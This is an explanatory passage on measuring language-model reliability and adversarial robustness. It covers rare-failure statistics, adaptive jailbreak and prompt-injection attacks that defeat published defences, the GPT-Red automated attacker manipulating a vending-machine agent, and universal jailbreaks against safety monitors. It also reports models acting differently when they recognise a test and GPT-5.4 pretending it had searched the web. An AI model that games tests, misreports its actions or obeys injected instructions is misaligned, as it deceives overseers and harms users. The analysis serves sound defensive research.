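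Such low rates matter because people use language models so much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that models receive billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times. A perfect score on 1,000 questions barely excludes a failure rate of 0.3%, which at that volume would mean three million failures a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times if more than a billion people kept AI agents running continuously.

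Commercial aviation has an even stricter standard. By convention, a large airliner should have a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop. Manufacturers instead rely largely on analysis, estimating how often individual parts fail and using those estimates to calculate how often a dangerous combination will occur.

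Nobody can yet break a language model down into parts with known failure rates in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. It says AI researchers, by contrast, cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

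The 3/p rule also assumes that the test inputs resemble later use and that testers notice every failure. Even then, the rule bounds only the average risk. After three million successes, a type of request that makes up one in ten million could still fail every time.

Software engineers define reliability for specific conditions of use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) applies this definition to language models, treating reliability as the probability that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without failure, for a specified mix of tasks. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without failure.

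A chatbot's average error rate can depend as much on the mix of questions it receives as on the model. Suppose it gets 0.1% of cooking questions and 5% of dosage questions wrong. On a recipe site where 1% of the questions concern medicines, it fails about 0.15% of the time. In a pharmacy where half of them do, it fails about 2.6% of the time, 17 times as often. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assumes that each task begins in a new session, so it does not cover agents whose early mistakes affect later steps.

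### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Developers can seldom run millions of trials for every kind of failure, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rates of rare failures from fewer trials. Most of this work relies on the partial randomness of language models' output. A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply when given the identical request again, and researchers can estimate the probability that it complies even when that probability is very small.

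Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and occasional mistakes could inflate the 74.0% figure considerably. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to about 63% of requests even if every answer were safe.

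To avoid generating so many answers, they used a statistical method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the difference. If p is the probability that the original model gives a particular answer and q is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, then

estimated risk = the average, over answers from the unsafe version, of (p / q) × h,

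where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. For example, if the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as only a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

This made it practical to compare many wordings, and the differences were very large. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, its estimated chance of answering harmfully was about one in eight million. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. A developer who tested only the original wording would have concluded that the model was almost certain to refuse.

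A few very large weights can make the estimate unstable, as with the re-weighted X-rays from a new scanner. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that this can happen if the unsafe version rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original does give. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead, repeatedly shifting their effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

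A developer also needs to know how bad the worst request will be once a model has far more users than testers. To forecast this, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate the probability that the model misbehaves on each test request. Let Q(n) be the probability of misbehavior that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that −ln(−ln Q(n)) increases roughly linearly with ln n when n is large. The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest test requests and extend it to larger n.

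In an invented example, the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.005% chance of causing misbehaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.7% chance. The straight line then predicts about 8% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 29% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test with 1,000 requests would probably record no misbehaviour, even though the line predicts that a deployment with 100,000 requests will include one that causes it more than a quarter of the time.

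Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This is imprecise, but a developer who only counted failures and found none would have no forecast. The method is sensitive to which requests are in the test, and it assumes that later requests come from the same distribution, so it cannot anticipate a new kind of request.

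### Differences between tests and actual use

Tests can even get the average wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice. It gives three reasons:

- Many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to. In multiple-choice tests, for instance, models can sometimes find the right answer through shortcuts.
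- Models with similar scores can behave differently with real users. In one study, models trained to sound warm made errors such as giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, but their benchmark scores barely changed.
- Testers cannot foresee every way a model might fail. Some models that refused a harmful request complied when the user put it in the past tense.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. The report draws on work published before December 2025, and its examples are stronger evidence that the gap exists than of how large it usually is.

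In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used several OpenAI models to compare two ways of predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in ChatGPT after a new model's release. One used a standard set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other simulated deployment by having the new model write the next reply in a random sample of recent conversations with real users. Among types of prohibited content whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, which is close to chance, while the simulation did so 92% of the time.

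One reason may be that standard tests are easy to recognise. When asked to tell tests from real conversations, a model labelled at least 98.9% of the material from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Realistic sampling brings estimates much closer to the rates seen in actual use, but large errors remain. The simulation predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, because many rates had hardly changed.

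The sample size also limits what a simulation can find. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Difficult prompts may be poor predictors of how often a model misbehaves, but testers still need them to look for failures this rare.

### Expected harm and severity

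One can reasonably ask why the worst case matters. A model may fail on a string of characters that no user will ever type, and that failure would harm nobody. People who make decisions under risk usually try to reduce expected harm, which is itself an average.

This objection is a good reason not to measure worst-case risk over every possible text. For current chatbots that risk is probably close to 100%, so it would not help a hospital choose between them. The set S has to consist of inputs that could plausibly occur. These include typos and ordinary rewordings, and also strings that only a computer search could find, provided someone has a motive to run one.

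But expected harm is a different average from the one that benchmarks report. It also weights each failure by its severity, c(x):

expected harm = Σ P(x) · r(x) · c(x).

Benchmark accuracy treats every error as equally severe and weights each kind of input by how often it appears in the benchmark. Suppose two pharmacy chatbots each answer a million questions. The first gives 10,000 slightly unhelpful answers and scores 99%. The second gives 1,000 slightly unhelpful answers and ten that lead a customer to take a dangerous overdose, and it scores 99.9%. If the pharmacy considers one overdose as bad as 10,000 unhelpful answers, the second chatbot does about ten times as much harm as the first (101,000 units compared with 10,000), even though it makes about a tenth as many errors.

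If one in 100,000 answers is dangerous, a test of 1,000 typical questions would miss the dangerous answers 99% of the time. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 300,000 questions without a dangerous answer. An average score can therefore be least able to detect the failures that contribute most to expected harm.

The argument from severity does not apply everywhere. A film recommendation service has no catastrophic errors, so its owner may need only the average score. The argument is also open to abuse, because anyone can make a remote possibility dominate the calculation by assigning it a large enough harm. A developer who gives up ordinary accuracy to prevent a rare failure should have evidence that the failure can happen, such as an actual example or an analysis of how it would occur.

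These calculations also treat the frequencies P(x) as fixed, which is reasonable only if nobody is choosing inputs to make the model fail.

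## How an adversary changes the odds of failure

If inputs arrive by chance, the harm a flaw causes depends on how often people run into it. An attacker looks for flaws on purpose, so a flaw's rarity in ordinary use offers little protection. The risk depends more on whether a failing input exists and whether an attacker has the time, money and access to find it. Premise 3 is that adversaries can find such inputs.

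Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail in one of every 100,000 attempts to get forbidden information out of it. A person who made ten attempts a day would need about 27 years to make 100,000 of them, but a program could do it in a few days. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

If a model fails on 1 in 100,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 300,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need the same number of attempts, all without a failure, to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence.

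Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reported results from the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The tests included prompt injections against an agent that operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one had worked reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached 86% after ten. The agent probably resisted nearly every attempt in some test situations and failed quickly in others. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

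The formula can also understate the defender's risk. An attacker who learns from each failure makes better attempts, so the chance of success per attempt rises.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test replays a list of known attacks, often ones that worked on older models. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and changes tactics in response. Fixed tests tend to overstate robustness because developers can train a model on the listed attacks or similar ones, and the score then mostly measures how well the model handles known attacks. A real attacker can try a new attack, which is out-of-distribution relative to the list.

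In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how large the overstatement can be. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attack method that seemed most likely to work. Three of the methods were automated and improved an attack over many rounds, using feedback on earlier versions. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

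The defences worked in four different ways, and none of the four held up:

- Two added instructions or markings to remind the model of the user's real task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday jobs for software agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, and an adaptive attack more than 95%.
- Some retrained the model on examples of attacks. One of these had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo, which rose to 96%.
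- Four were separate detectors that screen text for attacks. The adaptive attack got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.
- Others relied on a hidden check that attackers supposedly do not know about. One of these failed 76% of the time against an attack that used no knowledge of it, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

These percentages probably overstate a casual attacker's chance of success. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a large computing budget, and in some tests the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which a commercial service might hide. Security researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret. The human results also combine the successes of all contestants. Together they broke every scenario in a selected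 set, while an automated search broke 69%, but many individual contestants presumably failed.

Adaptive tests can also overstate robustness, since the next attacker may be cleverer than the testers. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can only fail to prove that a defence is broken. But adaptive tests overstate robustness less than fixed lists of attacks do, because the testers have looked for weaknesses specific to the defence. A list compiled before the defence existed could include an attack on those weaknesses only by luck.

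### A public competition and an automated attacker

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what was then the largest public red-teaming contest. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to get AI agents to break their operators' rules, for prizes worth $171,800. The agents ran on 22 leading language models in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, a medical assistant had to keep other patients' records from the user.

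About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded, and every model repeatedly failed on every type of forbidden behaviour. Measured by session rather than by attempt, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, and instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time. The higher rate for hidden instructions is a particular concern because agents have to read emails and web pages written by other people to be useful.

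Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts, most models broke the rules for nearly all of them. These attacks were chosen because they had already worked, so the rates do not show how a beginner would fare without them. A beginner who had the list would have a head start. Attacks that had broken the more robust models generally also worked on the weaker ones.

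A year later, OpenAI automated much of this work. Its July announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reported that the company's latest models scored so close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer reveal much. OpenAI had therefore trained a language model, GPT-Red, to look for new attacks.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training GPT-Red against several defender models that learned at the same time. In each round, GPT-Red received a goal, such as making an agent leak private data, and one place where it could insert material, such as a single email or web page. It could try attacks on the defender and revise them based on its responses before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earned a reward if the final attack worked, and the defender earned one for resisting it and still completing the user's task. As the defenders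 improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training for its main products.

GPT-Red broke nearly every model it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a replica of an earlier contest, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red also succeeded outside simulations, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

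OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model looks less robust when the attacks are less familiar. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions. For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues excluded the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, several sets of tasks, and the entire coding-agent domain from training. On this held-out material, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. Errors in the automatic grading account for some of the shortfall. Still, a model that resists nearly all attacks of one kind can fail often against another, and Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

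### Developers' latest figures

More recent models do better. The table combines the results for Claude Opus 4.6 with figures from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the 2025 competition, consists of 1,810 attacks selected from contests held in 2026.

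| Model | Prompt-injection test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a screen, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a screen, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21 |
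| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's indirect attacks | 15 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's indirect attacks | 15 | 8.5 |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18 on OpenAI's own test but only about three on Gray Swan's. A likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, which also generates the attacks in OpenAI's test, so the models are less familiar with outside attacks. The number of attempts does not explain the difference. If attempts were independent, allowing 15 on OpenAI's test would raise the success rate to about 44% for the older model and 3% for the newer one, which is still a 14-fold improvement.

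OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models saturate them. GPT-6 Astra now resists direct attacks 99.99% of the time. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet recorded on a Gray Swan benchmark.

TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are shares of attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in actual use. Most people are never attacked, so their risk is far lower. A determined attacker may succeed more often than the table's figures, because Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks are a fixed list. Someone who designed new attacks for GPT-6 Astra might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

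### Safeguards that are themselves learned

Robustness has an especially strong claim to count as a safety property when the system under attack is a safeguard, because an adversarial input can remove the protection it provides. In a film recommender, such an input produces only a bad recommendation. Most safeguards on foundation models are themselves products of machine learning. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, the filters that screen prompts and answers are trained classifiers, and the monitors that watch agents are often language models. Each can therefore fail on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, and protects people from attackers only to the extent that it is robust.

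The detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke were safeguards of this kind. Monitors have similar weaknesses. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems. These attacks work for many different forbidden requests, and OpenAI used them to improve the monitors. Nasr and colleagues add that the automatic graders in safety tests are also open to adversarial inputs. A fooled grader could label a harmful answer harmless, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

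Reward models can receive adversarial inputs even when no hostile person is involved. A reward model is a learned scorer that rates a language model's answers during training, and the training changes the language model so that its answers get higher ratings. Training is therefore a search for answers the scorer rates highly. If the scorer overrates certain bad answers, such as confident falsehoods that sound right, the search will tend to find them. Wallace and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they trained GPT-Red, which could have earned rewards through attacks that no real attacker could carry out. They used a mixture of ordinary code and language models to reject such attacks.

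Developers usually combine several safeguards. OpenAI, for example, describes layers of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. When requests aren't chosen to defeat the safeguards, how often the refusals and classifiers both fail depends on how correlated their failures are. An attacker searches for a request that defeats both, and needs to find only one.

Layers of safeguards still make the search harder, because a single input has to get past all of them. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. One layer can also make up for an accidental fault in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's newest flagship model that ran without its biological classifiers. This variant rarely refused the requests in a benchmark about evading biosecurity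 screening, whereas every variant with the full set of safeguards refused them. The classifiers made up for a gap in the model's training, but the benchmark used fixed requests, so it did not measure how well they would withstand an adaptive attacker. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more detectors did not stop their adaptive attacks, but they consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated ones.

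### Vassilev's impossibility argument

All the safeguards described so far have had weaknesses. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that better ones will too. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, who wrote the proof, said that no finite collection of guardrails (safeguards that enforce a policy about what users may ask) can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. The argument appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026.

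Let Π be the policy and Γ the set of prompts that it blocks. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if p is a valid proof of T. The theorem says that for any checker there is a true statement T such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

In words, there is a truth that the checker can never confirm. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

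1. Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text, and the policy will still block it.
2. Choose a number n. For each prompt x in Γ, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is more than n bits long".
3. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T is true for infinitely many prompts x.
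4. Now write a program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, in order of length, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
5. This program consists of a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is a million, for example, it takes 20 bits. If the instructions take 10,000 bits, the whole program has 10,020 bits, far fewer than a million.
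6. If the program ever output a prompt x, then a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and T would be false even though the checker had accepted a proof of it. So the program never outputs anything. The checker cannot prove T for any x in Γ, although T is true for infinitely many of them.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from this. The statement T concerns the length of the shortest program that can print a prompt, which measures how far the text can be compressed, not what it asks for. A filter can block a prompt without knowing how compressible it is. Moreover, x comes from Γ, which contains only prompts that the policy blocks. The theorem therefore shows that the checker cannot prove a certain fact about blocked prompts, but it does not identify any prompt that gets through.

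Before giving the proof, Vassilev offers a different example of T, "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable". If a statement like that were true but unprovable, a guardrail that acted only on proofs would let x through. However, the proof uses the statement about program length and doesn't connect it to the one about adversarial prompts. The fourth step also requires a program that can list the prompts in Γ, which presupposes a mechanical way of recognising what the policy forbids.

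A guardrail that blocks every prompt is the clearest example of the gap. Its Γ is the set of all prompts, which is infinite, so each step of the proof applies and there are truths about program length that no checker can prove, but no prompt evades the guardrail. The theorem also holds for a pharmacy chatbot that answers 100 approved questions with pharmacist-checked answers and rejects everything else, but an attacker can get only those 100 answers from it.

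Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. If people could agree on which prompts are harmful, a table listing the right decision for each one would be a finite guardrail that nobody could evade. Such a table is logically possible but far too large to build.

A company can't sell a useful product if its guardrail blocks everything, so a convincing impossibility theorem has to require the guardrail to let legitimate requests through. Under that requirement, no guardrail can be perfect for an idealised model that can run forever. A prompt could ask such a model to run a program and print forbidden instructions if the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs stop, so no guardrail could block all the harmful prompts of this kind and allow all the harmless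 ones. Real models stop after a limited time, however, so a guardrail with enough time of its own could run the model and check the answer.

### A limit based on cryptography

Filters are usually much smaller and faster than the models they protect, because developers do not want to double the computation for each answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that an attacker can exploit this difference in computing time to defeat a filter. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles use cryptography to seal a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, with no shortcut.

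The theorem, stated informally, applies to any source of innocent prompts that are varied enough to be hard to guess. For each such source, there is a second source that produces adversarial prompts about as quickly, and these prompts can lead some language model to give harmful answers. No filter that runs significantly faster than that model can distinguish prompts from the two sources, roughly because the filter doesn't have time to solve a puzzle that the model can solve.

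This theorem is about the filter's decisions, so it supports a conclusion about evasion. A filter that cannot tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones must let both through at nearly the same rate. If it lets through 99% of the innocent prompts, it will also let through about 99% of the adversarial ones. The theorem does not rule out a filter that blocks everything, because that filter blocks the innocent prompts too.

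However, the result shows only that some language model has this weakness, not that every model does, and it doesn't establish how easily someone could attack the chatbots people use today. It also depends on an assumption that cryptographers consider plausible but have not proved, and it does not apply to a filter that has as much computing time as the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* draws the more general conclusion that filtering harmful inputs without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle. Some developers have begun to use such access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity to detect its misuse in cyberattacks. The theorem gives a reason to prefer these classifiers to a small external filter, but it doesn't show how well they work.

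### Raising the attacker's cost

This may not matter much in practice. People use locks even though none is unbreakable, because a good one makes burglary more trouble than it is worth. Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the proof and has a similar aim, which is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. According to NIST, Vassilev recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers keep updating their guardrails, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

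If the chatbot fails once in 100,000 attempts and each attempt costs one cent, an attacker will spend $1,000 on average before one succeeds. Improving the safeguards tenfold raises the cost to $10,000, which is more than enough to protect a $500 gift card but not a customer database worth $1 million. If the company also closes any account after 50 suspicious attempts, the attacker needs 2,000 accounts to make 100,000 attempts.

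Developers sometimes respond quickly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated red-teaming to find and fix weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals exploit them. SecureBio told OpenAI about the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request in the benchmark, even without the classifiers.

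A jailbreak may also be less useful to an attacker than it looks. When a researcher reported jailbreaking Anthropic's Fable 5, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content. However, Anthropic was judging its own product and could find only what its monitoring could detect.

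An attacker can avoid the costs in the example in several ways. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the vending machine before it attacked the real one, so a limit on suspicious attempts would hardly have affected it. An attacker can also develop attacks on a model whose weights anyone can download and then try them on other models, since attacks often transfer. In a prompt injection, the attacker may not need an account with the service, only a web page that its agents will read. One successful attack can also work on many victims, so a search that costs $1,000 comes to ten cents per victim if the attack is used on 10,000 people.

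Nasr and colleagues warn against treating a defence as highly secure when breaking it takes only a modest amount of computation. Breaking good encryption would take more computation than any existing technology can supply. A defence that can be broken by running a cluster of processors for a day does not offer comparable security, even if needing that much computation would deter a teenager.

Finding and fixing weaknesses also works less well if the red team keeps finding the same one. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against a small language model on 560 practice tasks. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection separately and tested it with three new attacks. At worst, the version trained on the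 larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the version trained on the smaller one in 11. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons.

The test was small, and simple attacks had already beaten the original model on all 40 tasks. The researchers attribute the result to attack tools that tend to repeat a successful trick in different words, so thousands of attacks may teach the model to resist only a few techniques. They built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then worked in fewer than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

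Anyone who makes the reply about cost therefore accepts premise 3, that adversaries can find failing inputs, but disputes how much it matters. The reply is a good one for many products. A shop can refund a fraudulent order and fix the fault quickly, so it only needs to keep successful attacks rare and the losses small. Quick repair helps much less when a single successful attack does lasting damage. A hospital cannot recall patient records once someone has published them, and updating a chatbot does not take back instructions it has already given for making a pathogen. In such cases the developer has to know what resources an attacker would need to succeed once. Only adaptive testing with a stated budget and level of access can begin to show this.

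## Whether robustness improves by itself as models become more capable

Developers can make a model more robust by training it on attacks and unusual inputs, or they can build a more capable model and hope that robustness comes with it. A model that reads as well as an expert should not be confused by a typo, and a superintelligent one should not misread a photograph because someone altered a few pixels. If robustness does come with capability, it hardly needs a separate place in safety research, because ordinary commercial progress would supply it. A company that presented it as safety work would then be taking credit for something it was going to do anyway.

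If robustness improves by itself as models become more capable, more capable models should score higher on nearly every robustness test, and equally capable models should score about the same. If robustness is separate from capability, equally capable models should differ widely, depending on what their developers trained them to resist. In either case, new models should be more robust than old ones because developers improve capability and safeguards at the same time, so a rising trend does not show which view is right.

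### Which robustness tests track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, who had also co-written "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", tested the objection on dozens of models in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title is their term for presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. They listed plausible arguments for and against counting robustness as separate from capability, and concluded that such arguments are a poor guide and that researchers should instead measure how the two are related.

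One study collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, put the benchmarks on a common scale, and found the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. The study then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is negative if more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68.

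| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, swapped words and rephrasings | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes | 0.46 |
| GCG | Jailbreaks with a computed string of characters | −0.28 |
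| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| PGD | Small pixel changes computed to cause errors | −0.42 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model wrote | −0.43 |

The two image tests used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score. They compared 63 classifiers, all trained on attacked examples, a method called adversarial training.

This table has evidence for both sides. Scores on altered text and hard photographs correlated strongly with capability, while scores on jailbreaks and computed pixel changes did not. But the high correlations are partly due to how the tests are scored. The tests count correct answers on altered inputs, so a model that improves from 70% to 90% on ordinary questions and from 60% to 80% on altered ones looks more robust, even though the alterations still lower its score by ten points. (The effective robustness measure was designed to correct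 for this.) Ren and colleagues found that scores on the ordinary questions behind AdvGLUE had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, almost as high as scores on the altered ones.

The negative correlations have a different weakness. A model may resist an attack only because it is not capable enough to do what the attacker wants. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that hidden instructions succeeded against the tiny agent Qwen3-0.6B only 0.1% of the time, but the agent completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks. Both figures rose sharply for mid-sized agents. Including very weak models in a comparison can therefore make capability look more dangerous than it is.

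### Later comparisons of equally capable models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that resistance to attack is only loosely related to capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests and gave models 50 forbidden requests in three kinds of jailbreak. The correlation between capability and resistance was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. The larger figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60) but positive, unlike the figures from 2024.

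Equally capable models also differed widely in robustness. GPT-4.1-nano and Llama-3.3-70B both score about 50% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. When Wang and colleagues tested them with prompt injections, GPT-4.1-nano resisted 94% of the attacks and Llama-3.3-70B resisted 31%, counting only valid outputs. After the researchers adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for more than half of the remaining variation in the jailbreak rankings, though some of that could be chance because the comparison included few models from each developer.

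*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports a similar result from a public competition. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Capability and robustness were weakly correlated, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both very capable and very vulnerable.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks, 53.0% and 52.8%. But when a careless action could do harm, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%, counting only cases where the agent did something relevant. This tests judgement more than robustness, and the study covered only eight models. Results from so few models can mislead. Wang and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of −0.64 between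 two safety tests among seven models, but it disappeared when they compared 18.

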